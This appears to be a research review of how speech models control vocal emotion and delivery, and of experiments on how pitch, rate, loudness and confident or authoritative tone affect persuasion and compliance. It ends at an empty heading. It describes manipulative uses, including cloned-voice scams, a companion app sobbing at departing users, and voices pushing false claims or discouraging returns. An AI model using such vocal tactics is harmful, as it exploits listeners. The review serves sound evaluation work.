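# Affective Voice Control as a Persuasion Capability in Speech Models

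## How speech models control a voice, and what counts as persuasion

Affective voice control is an AI system's ability to set the emotion and manner of its speech, either on instruction or in response to the listener. Many speech products of 2026 offer it. A developer can ask in ordinary English for a warm, unhurried voice or a whisper, and some products adjust their tone to the emotion in the user's speech. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). Yet research on how language models influence people has dealt mostly with text, as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues observe in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026).

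### One sentence, two deliveries

Suppose a bank clerk reads out the sentence "Your account closes on Friday unless you call us today" twice, first calmly and then urgently. The words are the content of the message, and a transcript records them in full. Everything that a transcript leaves out is the delivery, and much of it is measurable. Plausible figures for the two readings would be these:

| Measure | Calm reading | Urgent reading | Difference |
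|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 200 Hz | 220 Hz | 1.65 semitones higher |
| Pitch range | 180 to 240 Hz (5.0 semitones) | 180 to 270 Hz (7.0 semitones) | 2.0 semitones wider |
| Loudness | 60 dB | 66 dB | 6 dB louder |
| Speaking rate | 3 syllables per second | 5 syllables per second | 2 more per second |

Pitch here means the rate at which the speaker's vocal folds open and close, in hertz (cycles per second). Listeners hear pitch differences as ratios, so phoneticians convert hertz to semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. The distance in semitones between two pitches is 12 × log2 of their ratio. A rise from 200 to 220 Hz is about 1.65 semitones, while the same 20 Hz rise in a deeper voice, from 100 to 120 Hz, is about 3.2. Decibels also express a ratio, and an increase of 6 decibels means roughly double the sound pressure. The sentence has 15 syllables, so the calm reading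 lasts five seconds and the urgent one three.

Every row of the table describes prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and stress of speech. A listener will probably also hear displayed emotion, such as worry or pressure, in the second reading. It comes partly from prosody and partly from sounds that aren't in the table, such as a tremor or a sigh. Emotion can be displayed whether or not anyone feels it. Vocal identity consists of the features, including timbre, accent and apparent age, that let a listener recognize who is speaking, or what kind of person. The clerk keeps one identity across both readings, and a colleague could match the clerk's pace and pitch exactly and still sound like someone else.

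The vocal cues for emotion and speaker identity overlap. A higher pitch can suggest excitement or a younger speaker, so an experimenter who raises the pitch of a recording may unintentionally change who seems to be speaking. Some software combines the two by design. The version of Voxtral TTS described in Mistral's *Text to Speech* copies a voice along with its intonation, rhythm and emotion from a two- or three-second clip supplied by the user, so swapping the clip changes all of them at once.

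### Chains and single models

According to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most deployed voice assistants are chains of three models. A speech-recognition model turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. The first step discards how the user spoke. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) acknowledges that such chains ignored cues such as tone and pacing. If a user says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice, the language model receives only the words. A developer can recover some of the lost information by adding a component that describes the voice in text, and *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hume AI product that does this.

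At the output stage, the text-to-speech model sets both the speaker and the emotion. The French company Mistral sells the parts for such a chain as its Voxtral 3 family. Mistral's *Voice* describes preset and cloned voices that customers can direct with 34 emotion tags and 2 pace tags. Eleven v4, a model from the speech company ElevenLabs, takes freer cues. A writer puts a word such as "whispers" or "worried" in square brackets in the script, and the model follows it as a stage direction instead of reading it aloud, as Limebear explains in *What are Audio Tags?*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS can create a new voice from a written description or, with the speaker's consent, copy a real one from seconds of audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*.

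Because tags like these are plain text, the language model in the middle of the chain can write them into its replies and choose an emotion for each line without processing audio.

A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly. Most such models predict sequences of tokens, as text models do, so sound must first be converted into tokens, and the choice of tokens determines how much of a speaker's delivery is preserved. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) traces how the methods changed. Tokens of 2020 and 2021 preserved what a speaker said but lost the speaker's identity and prosody. Audio-compression methods then kept the sound but made language harder for a model to learn. Later designs combined the linguistic content and the sound in one stream. Mimi, the encoder in the speech model Moshi, cuts speech into 12.5 frames a second and gives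 each frame eight tokens, one mainly for what the speaker says and seven for the remaining acoustic detail, which makes 100 tokens a second. A model that predicts all eight produces emotion and vocal identity along with the words, without a separate text-to-speech system.

In NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, which Roy and colleagues built on Moshi, a developer can set the model's identity before the conversation starts. The developer feeds a short voice sample into the channel that will carry the model's speech, and a written role, such as a named agent at a health insurer, into a parallel channel for its text. The model then speaks in the sampled voice. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, PersonaPlex scored 0.57 against the sample, while Moshi, which has a fixed voice, scored 0.10. Once the data were ready, the additional training took six hours on eight graphics processors, so adding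 control over the speaker required fairly little computation.

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which reached ChatGPT in July 2026 and outside developers in September, has separate settings for a voice's identity and manner. *Prompting GPT-Live*, from OpenAI, describes a process in which a developer first chooses a built-in voice, makes one from a recording or designs one from a description, then writes instructions to shape its personality and delivery. Two of the sample recordings use the same designed voice, "Cleo". The instruction for one specifies a radio announcer's fastest clear pace, while the other specifies about half the usual speed, with longer syllables and no long silences.

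A style instruction is text that steers the model while it generates speech, whereas a playback control only plays the generated speech faster or slower. OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide*, written for an earlier voice model, makes this distinction. It also includes one reply that starts very happy, turns sad midway and ends very angry.

Handling audio in one model does not guarantee this kind of control. xAI describes its Grok Realtime as a speech-to-speech system, but its *Prompting Guide* says that the prompt governs the agent's words and not the sound of its voice. The guide advises developers to remove requests about speaking rate or emotion, or to rewrite them as rules about wording. Delivery can also change without a developer's instruction. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a feature called Affective Dialog, in which the model responds to the user's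 emotional expression. The payments company Block goes further with a model previewed in *Dessa*, which learned only from recorded human speech and produces its own words, timing and manner.

### Full-duplex speech

A turn-based assistant waits to reply until a small detector registers silence, about 300 milliseconds of it in the older chains that Lu and colleagues describe. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so either side can interrupt. OpenAI says GPT-Live can switch many times a second between talking, listening, pausing and interrupting. A chain can also be full-duplex, and the system in *DuplexCascade* does this by cutting the conversation into very short "micro-turns".

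The main additions to delivery are timing and sound during the other person's turn. OpenAI's sample instructions for an encouraging coach call for roughly eight to twelve small reactions, such as "yeah" or "there you go", while the user talks for half a minute. Someone working out an opinion aloud could hear approval or doubt after every clause, which is not possible in an exchange of written messages.

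These sounds also make it harder to separate content from delivery. OpenAI's server derives a written conversation from the continuous audio, and Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become a separate message. Whether such a sound counts as content then depends on the person or system that made the transcript.

GPT-Live also departs from both basic architectures in that its voice model handles ordinary talk and passes harder questions to a text model. Developers can pair the voice model with GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). One model can supply the substance of an argument and another its sound, so a test of the text model alone would miss the delivery.

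### Persuasion, compliance and manipulation

Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by a message. Researchers usually measure it by asking the same question before and after the message. Frantzi and colleagues, for example, asked people before and after a spoken conversation with an AI whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. A participant who moves from 4 to 6 because of the conversation has been persuaded.

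Compliance means doing what a speaker asks, whether or not any belief has changed. A customer may think the bank's warning is nonsense and phone anyway, just to stop the messages, and a belief scale would not measure that compliance. A listener can also accept every word of an appeal for blood donors and never book an appointment.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. A companion app that puts a sob into its voice whenever a lonely user tries to hang up would be manipulating that user, even if it said only "Goodbye, then". Manipulation is a method, and persuasion and compliance are results it can produce, so one phone call can involve all three. If a grandfather mistakes a cloned voice for his grandson's and sends money, he has been persuaded of something false and has complied with the caller's request, and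 the caller has manipulated him by deceiving him.

An expressive voice is not manipulative in itself. When people talk, tone often carries real information, because a speaker who sounds sure often has good reason to be. But a developer can make a synthetic voice sound sure regardless of the evidence, and a listener who takes that tone as a sign of good evidence may then give the claim more weight than it deserves. Researchers would need experiments to measure how often this happens.

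### Measuring what delivery adds

An effect size measures how large a difference is. For ratings, researchers often divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people who hear the urgent bank warning rate its credibility at 6.0 out of 10, people who hear the calm one give it 5.5, and the standard deviation is 2.5, the effect size is 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the urgent group would give a higher rating than a random member of the calm group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if delivery made no difference. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from just above zero to about 0.4, so even a fair-sized experiment can leave a small effect quite uncertain. For compliance, a difference in percentage points is simpler. If 30% of one group phone the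 bank and 24% of the other do, the gap is 6 points.

A matched-text design gives every group the same words and varies only the delivery. Let Y(c, d) stand for the average rating, or the share of people who comply, when listeners hear content c with delivery d. The experiment estimates

Y(c, urgent) − Y(c, calm),

and random assignment of listeners to the two readings makes it reasonable to credit the gap to the voice. Comparing a voice with a written page answers a different question, because a reader can skim or go back over a line.

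Matching the words across conditions is easy with text-to-speech, because the experimenter can keep the script and change the tags. It is harder with a speech-to-speech model, because an instruction to sound friendly may change the words as well. OpenAI cautions that exact wording can vary when someone tries one of its sample prompts. The experimenter has to make the model read a fixed passage or compare transcripts afterwards. Neither method works in live conversation, where each reply depends on what the person has just said. Not every study of "how" an AI speaks is about delivery. Frantzi and colleagues separate a model's arguments from the way it manages a conversation, but they look for conversation management in validation, hedging and other moves that appear in a transcript and therefore belong to content.

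A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping an attacker break into computer systems. The developer uses the result to decide on safeguards or whether to release the model. The test measures what the model can do when someone deliberately tries to elicit the behaviour, which may be well beyond what it does in everyday use.

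When the model speaks, the evaluator must also choose what to grade. Transcript scoring grades a spoken answer by its words alone, and OpenAI used it for most tests of spoken output in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). For a test of persuasion, this works only if Y(c, d) stays about the same across deliveries. Transcript scoring gives the calm and urgent bank warnings the same grade because their words are the same. If the urgent one leads more customers to call, that grade is wrong by the difference. The error may also vary by message, since urgency that helps a warning could weaken an apology.

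## Experiments with human speakers

Psychologists studied persuasive delivery for decades before synthetic voices were good enough to test. They asked actors to read a script in different ways, or altered recordings electronically, and then measured what listeners thought. Many of the experiments used the same text in each version, so they give a first estimate of how much a voice can add to a message.

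### Speech rate and pitch

In 1976 Norman Miller and colleagues tried to convince people that caffeine was bad for them. The message persuaded more listeners at about 195 words per minute than at about 100, and the faster speaker also seemed more credible. Chaiken (1980) cited the result to support the idea that people often accept or reject a message based on their reaction to its source, without examining the arguments.

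In *Effects of Pitch and Speech Rate on Personal Attributions* (1979), Apple, Streeter and Krauss altered recordings of men answering interview questions, shifting the pitch up or down by 20% (three to four semitones) and stretching or compressing the speech by 30%. Listeners judged speakers with higher voices less truthful and more nervous, and slower speakers less truthful and less persuasive. These are only impressions of the speaker, though, and a listener can call a voice persuasive without changing their opinion.

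Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found in 1991 that fast speech could also make a message less persuasive. Shortly after the United States raised its legal drinking age to 21, they played students a message for or against the new limit. According to a summary in Barking Up The Wrong Tree's *How To Speak Persuasively*, the message in favour, which most students disliked, worked best when the speaker talked fast and worst when the speaker talked slowly. The opposite was true of the message against the limit. Fast speech probably leaves listeners less time to think, so those who disagree form fewer objections and those who agree add fewer supporting reasons.

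Smith and Shaffer examined this more closely in 1995, using strong and weak arguments read at 180 or 220 words per minute. People who think carefully about a message should agree much more with strong arguments than with weak ones. Fast speech reduced that difference whether the topic was highly or moderately relevant to listeners, but it made the message more persuasive only when relevance was moderate. Moore and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 1986, when very rapid speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. These results suggest that fast speech helps speakers most when their arguments are weak.

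The wider literature is inconsistent. In *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) cite eleven publications in which faster speech helped and three that found no general advantage. They also cite some of the eleven as evidence that fast speech can do harm. They suspected that the results conflicted partly because studies compared only two speeds at a time. Studies also define "fast" differently. Miller's fast speech, at 195 words per minute, was closer to Smith and Shaffer's moderate speed than to their fast one.

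In six studies with 3,958 participants, Guyer and colleagues tested a range of speaking speeds, using software that left the rest of the prosody unchanged. Speeding up very slow speech made the speaker seem more confident and led people to think harder about the arguments. At higher speeds, both gains levelled off or reversed. Even a moderate increase in speed can backfire if the arguments are weak, because listeners who think harder notice the flaws.

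### How people speak when they try to persuade

Actors and editing programs produce the delivery a researcher has in mind, which may differ from how people speak when they are trying to persuade someone. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, let ordinary speakers choose their own delivery. In the first of their four experiments, 24 people recorded the same positive review of a television twice, once as they normally would and once in a way that might persuade someone to buy it. They could not change the words, and a successful recording could earn them entry into a raffle for a $50 gift card. Each listener then heard one recording and rated the television on a scale from 1 to 7.

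The second experiment used the television again. In the third, speakers wrote their own short reviews of a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. In the fourth, listeners chose between doing that task and a similar one about body posture.

| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Ordinary reading | Persuasive reading | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
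| 1: television | 24 | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 (0.001 to 0.29) |
| 2: television | 49 | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.29) |
| 3: faces task | 45 | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.39) |
| 4: choice of task | 2 | 1,313 | 76% chose it | 81% chose it | odds ratio 1.40 (1.07 to 1.83) |

The first three effects are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 means that a random listener to the persuasive reading would give a higher rating than a random listener to the other reading about 54% of the time. For 0.28, the figure is about 58%. The first result only just excludes zero. The first two results are also not independent, because the 49 speakers in Experiment 2 included the 24 from Experiment 1.

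The fourth result is based on only two speakers, one man and one woman. Van Zant and Berger chose them from a new group of 44 speakers because their loudness changed by a typical amount between readings while other features of their voices changed little. Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that they may have selected unusually effective persuaders this way.

Across the first three experiments, people trying to persuade spoke louder, varied their loudness more, raised their pitch and talked slightly faster. The 44 new speakers wore clip-on microphones so that leaning towards the computer would not make their recordings louder. They also spoke louder and at a higher pitch, but not faster. These increases were slight, averaging 1 decibel and 0.9 semitones, and were smaller than the differences between the bank clerk's two readings.

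Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. Similarly, Packwood found in 1974 that counsellors spoke louder in the recordings that judges rated most persuasive than in those rated least persuasive. But when Van Zant and Berger adjusted statistically for both loudness measures, the effect of the persuasive reading on attitudes fell only from 0.10 to 0.09 on a standardized scale. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than these two features, and a developer could not reproduce it just by raising the volume.

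### Why listeners did not resist

People often resist when they notice that someone wants to persuade them. A persuasive voice might avoid this resistance by going unnoticed, so Van Zant and Berger tried to make the speaker's aim obvious. In Experiment 1, half of the listeners read a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In Experiment 2, half heard the speaker say, "I would like to convince you to purchase this Smart TV". Both warnings made people like the television less, and the spoken one had an effect of 0.32, larger than the effect of delivery in any of the three rating experiments. Neither warning measurably reduced the advantage of the persuasive reading.

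That evidence is weaker than it looks, because with an effect as small as 0.15, even an experiment with 700 people could easily fail to detect that a warning had cut the effect in half. Experiment 3 is a better test because listeners were asked directly whether the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them. After the persuasive reading, they agreed more than after the ordinary one (4.56 against 4.18 out of 7) and still liked the task more.

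Van Zant and Berger attribute the effect to perceived confidence. In every experiment the persuasive reading made the speaker sound more confident, and most or all of its advantage disappeared once they adjusted for ratings of confidence. In Experiment 4, listeners seemed to take the reviewer's confidence as a sign of really liking the task. They also rated the persuasive speakers as more likable and more competent, but neither rating helped explain their choices.

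Perceived sincerity may explain why listeners did not resist. Listeners in Experiment 4 noticed the attempt to persuade but still rated the speaker as more sincere (5.61 against 5.10). Earlier research suggests that people treat tone of voice as spontaneous and hard to control, so they give a confident speaker the benefit of the doubt. However, the speakers in Experiment 3 reported trying harder to convey confidence in the persuasive reading. The assumption that tone is spontaneous is even less safe for synthetic speech, where a developer sets the tone.

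The experiments don't establish that confidence caused the persuasion. The experimenters varied how the review was read but only measured how confident the speaker sounded, so a listener who already liked the television for some other reason might have rated its reviewer as more confident. To test whether confidence was the cause, a researcher would have to change how confident a speaker sounds without changing anything else about the voice, which is hard to do with a human reader.

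Experiment 3 also compared delivery with wording. Half the speakers were told to write a persuasive review, but their texts were no more persuasive than ordinary ones. Van Zant and Berger conclude that people persuade better through their voices than through language. But the speakers were amateur writers who wrote only three to six sentences, and those trying to persuade used, if anything, more tentative words. The result might differ for a skilled writer or a language model.

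### A confident voice as shortcut or bias

If confidence does persuade, it could do so through more than one mental process. *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) starts from the elaboration likelihood model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. "Elaboration" is how much careful thought a person gives a message. It depends on both motivation and ability, so boredom or distraction can reduce it.

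When people give a message little thought, they can use a confident voice as a shortcut ("she sounds sure, so she's probably right"). When they think hard, the voice can bias their thoughts about the arguments. For example, a customer who is cooking dinner may believe the bank's warning that an account will close on Friday simply because the clerk sounds certain. A customer who listens closely may wonder why the bank would close an account, and the clerk's certain tone could make an innocent explanation come to mind more easily than a suspicious one. This customer then also believes the warning, but because of the explanation they thought of.

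The first experiment in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) involved 394 people, who heard fast or slow speech with pitch that fell or rose at the ends of phrases. Another experiment varied overall pitch and controlled how much attention participants could give to the speech. Some had to remember an eight-digit number while they listened, and were told that the researchers would probably never read their answers. Others sat in a quiet space and were made to feel personally responsible for the outcome. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion on the topic, listed their thoughts and marked each as positive or negative.

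Lower pitch made the speaker seem more confident to both groups. Among distracted listeners, those who heard more confidence held more favourable attitudes, but their thoughts were no more positive. Among attentive listeners, thoughts became more positive, and that shift accounted for the change in attitude. The experiment on speed and intonation produced the same two patterns. If the account is right, advice to listen carefully would change how a confident voice influences listeners but would not remove its influence.

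Opinions that people reach through careful thought usually last longer and predict behaviour better than those they reach through a shortcut. A confident voice might therefore have more lasting effects when it biases careful thinking than when a distracted person goes along with it. As of their 2021 review, Guyer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this for vocal confidence.

When nothing in particular makes people pay attention or keeps them from doing so, the speaker's voice can change how much they think about a message. A confident speaker may seem worth listening to, which helps a strong argument and hurts a weak one, such as that people should get vaccinated because the syringes are colourful. The 2021 review reports an experiment in which falling intonation had this effect on a proposal that students work for their university in return for lower tuition. However, an earlier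 intonation experiment in Guyer's thesis, *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* (2016), found no evidence for the proposed mechanism. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) concluded from three further experiments that falling intonation makes speakers more persuasive only in certain circumstances.

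Attentive listeners do not always respond to a confident voice. In another study described in the 2021 review, people who believed their answers were especially important heard about a course in either public speaking or photography. A confident voice made the public-speaking course more attractive, presumably because it was evidence of what the course could teach, but it had no such effect for the photography course. A later experiment in Spanish had the same result.

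The photography result fits poorly with the claim that vocal confidence biases careful thinking. Guyer and colleagues could reply that this bias occurs only when information is ambiguous, and that the description of the photography course may not have been ambiguous enough. But a theory in which a voice can act as a shortcut, a bias, a piece of evidence or a prompt to think more can explain many results after the fact. It is easiest to test when researchers fix the level of attention in advance and predict which process will appear, as in the 2019 experiments.

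### Compliance

Fewer studies have measured listeners' behavior. In Van Zant and Berger's fourth experiment, people made a real choice, but both options were short research tasks and neither required them to give anything up. The persuasive reading also made the speakers seem slightly pushier, and listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to pick the recommended task. A forceful voice may work better for someone with power over the listener, whereas these listeners heard reviews from strangers they had no reason to fear.

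Some of the older work on compliance used requests for help. In a 1980 experiment by Judith Hall, people who were good at reading emotion in voices complied more with one tone of voice, while people who were poor at it complied more with another. Hall had only 43 participants, which is few for such a complicated pattern. Buller (1984) followed up this puzzling result in *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity in a Persuasive Interaction*, and proposed that poor readers of emotion form bad first impressions of strangers.

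Buller and Aune (1988), in *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance*, tested a different explanation, taken from accommodation theory. According to this theory, people adjust their speech towards or away from a partner's, and similarity makes the partner more attractive. In *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance* (1992), they reasoned that someone who talks at a listener's own pace might also create a sense of obligation to help. They used nine speech rates to find each person's preferred pace, then presented requests for help at four rates, from unacceptably slow to unacceptably fast.

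Listeners felt closer to speakers whose speech rate was similar to their own and judged them more sociable. Similarity had no direct relationship with compliance, but people who rated the speaker higher for immediacy (a sense of involvement and closeness) did comply more. Matching may therefore have encouraged help indirectly by increasing immediacy. However, the link between immediacy and compliance is a correlation, and people who are inclined to help may also feel closer to whoever is asking. The experiment is better evidence that a speech system would build rapport by adapting its pace to the user than that it would increase compliance.

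In a more natural setting, José Benki and colleagues studied how telephone interviewers sounded when they invited people to take part in surveys. The most successful callers spoke at about 3.5 words per second, or 210 words per minute, as Nicholson reported for *Scientific American*. This rate, which Nicholson calls "a nice comfy pace", is close to Smith and Shaffer's fast condition. Callers who paused did better than those who were perfectly fluent, while varied pitch made no difference. By contrast, Oksenberg and colleagues had found in 1986 that interviewers with more varied pitch were better at getting people to agree to a long call. Interviewers in such studies bring their own voices and habits, so a caller's success may partly reflect experience or word choice.

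### Limits of the designs

Nearly all of these experiments used short recordings and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Listeners could not interrupt or ask questions, and nobody checked a week later whether their opinions had lasted. An effect of 0.2 from one brief review could grow over a long conversation, or fade once the listener got used to the voice. The speakers were also strangers, so the experiments did not measure any influence a familiar voice might have.

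Much of the evidence comes from students. Guyer and colleagues' first experiment on speaking speed (2024) used 332 undergraduates at a Canadian university, drawn from a population with an average age of 18 and about three women to every man. Van Zant and Berger recruited listeners online, with an average age of about 35, but most of their speakers were in their twenties and all came from two universities. Their messages always recommended something, so the results may not apply to a voice that warns or criticizes. No one had to give up money or a political conviction.

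Van Zant and Berger measured untrained speakers who had received no advice on how to sound persuasive, and they expect that better technique could produce larger effects. The small average effects among these speakers are therefore not an upper limit on how persuasive a voice can be, and they are a poor guide to the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

It is also difficult to tell which feature of a voice produced an effect. People usually raise their pitch when they speak louder. This may be why Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their pitch when they wanted to sound confident, although the listeners in Guyer's experiments heard confidence in lower voices. An actor who tries to talk faster may also talk louder, and compressing a recording to speed it up can make it sound unnatural. Newer software can change one feature without changing the others, but researchers do not always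 use it that way. In the experiment on public speaking and photography, the confident voice was both lower and faster, so it is unclear whether pitch, speed or the combination made the difference.

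## Experiments that change a synthetic voice

Changing one feature of a generated voice can change another. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) told 22 voices from Google and OpenAI to read the same 105-word script in either a polite and formal or a casual and informal way. Neither instruction mentioned speed, but all 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices were significantly slower in the polite version. Google's Charon voice averaged 48.4 seconds for the polite reading and 32.7 for the casual one, or about 130 and 193 words per minute. A listener who trusted one reading more than the other might be responding to its politeness or to its pace.

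### Requests and customer-service calls

In *Voice and choice*, Székely, Higginbotham and Possemato (2024) built a text-to-speech model with separate controls for speech rate and energy. They used it to generate eight requests, such as "Would you mind if I opened the windows?", at two speeds and three levels of vocal effort, in a male, a female and a gender-ambiguous voice. The wording of each request was the same in all 18 versions. Listeners heard the recordings in pairs and chose the request they would be more likely to grant.

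Faster speech and greater effort both made people more willing to help, by amounts that depended on the speaker's apparent gender. Effort mattered more when the speaker wanted the listener to do something, such as turn down the music, than when the speaker wanted permission. But "effort" here includes higher pitch and stronger stress on words as well as more energy, because these occur together in the spontaneous conversation the model learned from. The listeners also only imagined the situation and did not have to carry out the requests.

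A larger matched-text study appeared in November 2026. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) used 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives. Six commercial text-to-speech systems read the transcripts, with eight voices per system and no instructions about delivery. Each of the 654 listeners heard a customer speak, followed by two versions of the same reply. Half judged which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose which agent they would prefer to talk to. The two versions had identical words, but the voices differed in identity as well as prosody.

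When listeners compared a synthetic voice with the actor's own recording, they judged the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred Cartesia's system, the most popular, in 49% of trials, about as often as they preferred the actor. The systems' rankings also differed between the two questions. Google's system had a 33% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness and a 49% chance on preference, while Rime's had a 68% chance on human-likeness and a 49% chance on preference.

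Listeners tended to prefer voices that spoke faster and paused less between clauses, and to rate them as more human-like. Voices with more varied pitch were also preferred, but were not rated as more human-like. These are correlations across existing voices, and Girard and colleagues did not adjust each feature separately. They found that voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems themselves. An experiment that compares one cheerful voice with one serious voice may therefore measure a preference between two synthetic speakers instead of an effect of cheerfulness. The study measured how appealing the agents were, not how persuasive they were.

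### A camera recommendation, and voice against text

People usually stress the part of a sentence that is new to the listener. If a customer has already asked for a light camera, a salesperson who recommends one that is "light and waterproof" will probably stress "waterproof". A synthetic voice that stresses "light" instead can sound as if it has not followed the conversation.

In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent is more persuasive when its vocal stress matches what the user already knows. An agent recommended a camera to 212 people using text, a standard synthetic voice or a voice with the matched stress pattern. People who heard the matched voice had a more favourable attitude to the brand than people who read text. The voice also seemed more human and its recommendation more personal, and these two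 impressions statistically accounted for the difference in attitude.

Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech must reach a certain quality before people respond to it as human-like, and that better stress can lift it over that threshold. Isolating the effect of prosody requires comparing the two voices, and their abstract reports no advantage for the matched voice over the standard one. A gain over text could also include the effect of hearing any voice at all. Suppose average attitudes were 4.0 for text, 4.3 for the standard voice and 4.5 for the matched voice. With about 70 people per group, only the 0.5 gap between text and the matched voice might be statistically significant, even though better stress had added just 0.2. The abstract also does not specify whether all three agents used identical words. As Van Zant and Berger did with confidence, the researchers measured impressions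 of humanness and personalisation but did not manipulate them, so these impressions may not have caused the change in attitude.

Other marketing research does not consistently favour voice over text. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, a preregistered experiment with 450 people, a text assistant seemed more human than two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation on screen. Seeming more human improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. The camera experiment favoured voice instead, but in both experiments the agent that seemed more human was more persuasive.

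*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) reviews further conflicting results. Rzepka and colleagues found that people searching for information enjoyed a speech agent more than a text agent and found it less effort to use. Gaiser and Utz found that voice messages seemed more credible than written ones, even when they had problems with accuracy. But when Leschanowsky and colleagues asked 343 people to respond to requests for permission to use their data, people were less likely to accept by voice than by text, which the researchers link to the mental effort of listening. It may also matter whether the other party is a human or an AI. In the online experiments in *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023), people preferred to disclose information to human agents by voice and to AI agents by text.

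### Authority and emotion in Mandarin

"Dark patterns" are design features that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tone of voice could work this way in Mandarin. The researchers used female voices from the Chinese company Xunfei to produce authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain speech at normal and exaggerated strength, along with a neutral voice. Thirty-six people (average age 22.6) then used a mock website.

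In the shopping scenario, the voice recommended a product, urged people to buy and later discouraged returns and bad reviews. In the question-answering scenario, it presented false information about politics, climate and health. People clicked on a product or a piece of information in some tasks and gave ratings on seven-point scales in the others.

| Measure | Voice | Neutral | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
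| Chose the target product | Authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% (61.7% if exaggerated) |
| Chose the false information | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Chose the false information | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Chose the false information | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Intention to buy | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Intention to buy | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 (3.24 if exaggerated) |
| Trust after a purchase | Emotional | 3.06 | 3.67 (3.47 if exaggerated) |
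| Trust in climate claims | Emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Trust in climate claims | Friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Trust in climate claims | Urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| Trust in health information | Emotional | 4.41 | 3.47 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%. With 36 participants, however, 2.9% probably represents one person, and if one more person had made the same choice at the start, the percentage increase would have been half as large. The difference of 58.8 percentage points is a better measure and is still very large.

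The voice's authority may not fully explain the effect. The altered voice read the target option, apparently while a neutral voice read the alternatives. Any change of voice would make the target stand out, and some participants may have guessed that they were supposed to pick it. An experimenter could test this by using the neutral voice for the target and the authoritative voice for the alternatives, or by using the authoritative voice for every option.

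The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices. Average intention to buy ranged from 2.88 to 3.50 across the groups of neutral baseline recordings. This spread of 0.62 is almost as large as the biggest improvement any voice produced, 0.64. Differences between the products or texts, or chance in a small sample, could therefore explain much of the variation in ratings.

The words were not strictly fixed either. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not directly manipulate the text, but also that they made small adjustments to suit the voice. If the authoritative voice were given a slightly more forceful sentence, the effect of that wording would be attributed to delivery. Damann, Knox and Lucas describe the opposite problem in research on political speeches, where analyzing only the text gives biased results if speakers change their vocal style along with their words and listeners respond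 to that style.

The labels also describe the voices only roughly. The normal emotional voice was about 4.6 semitones higher than the neutral one, which most listeners would notice, but the normal authoritative voice was only 0.7 semitones lower. Measured by sound onsets per second, the "urgent" recordings were slightly slower than the neutral ones. The exaggerated urgent recording, which may have put people off, was almost 10 decibels quieter than the normal urgent one.

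Emotion in the voice increased trust in some tasks and reduced it in others. It helped after a purchase, when the voice was used to try to prevent a complaint, and slightly increased trust in the climate claims. It reduced trust in the health information by almost a full point, and one participant said it made the information "seem less objective". In the shopping task, exaggerating the emotion removed most of the increase in intention to buy.

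### Confident and doubtful clones

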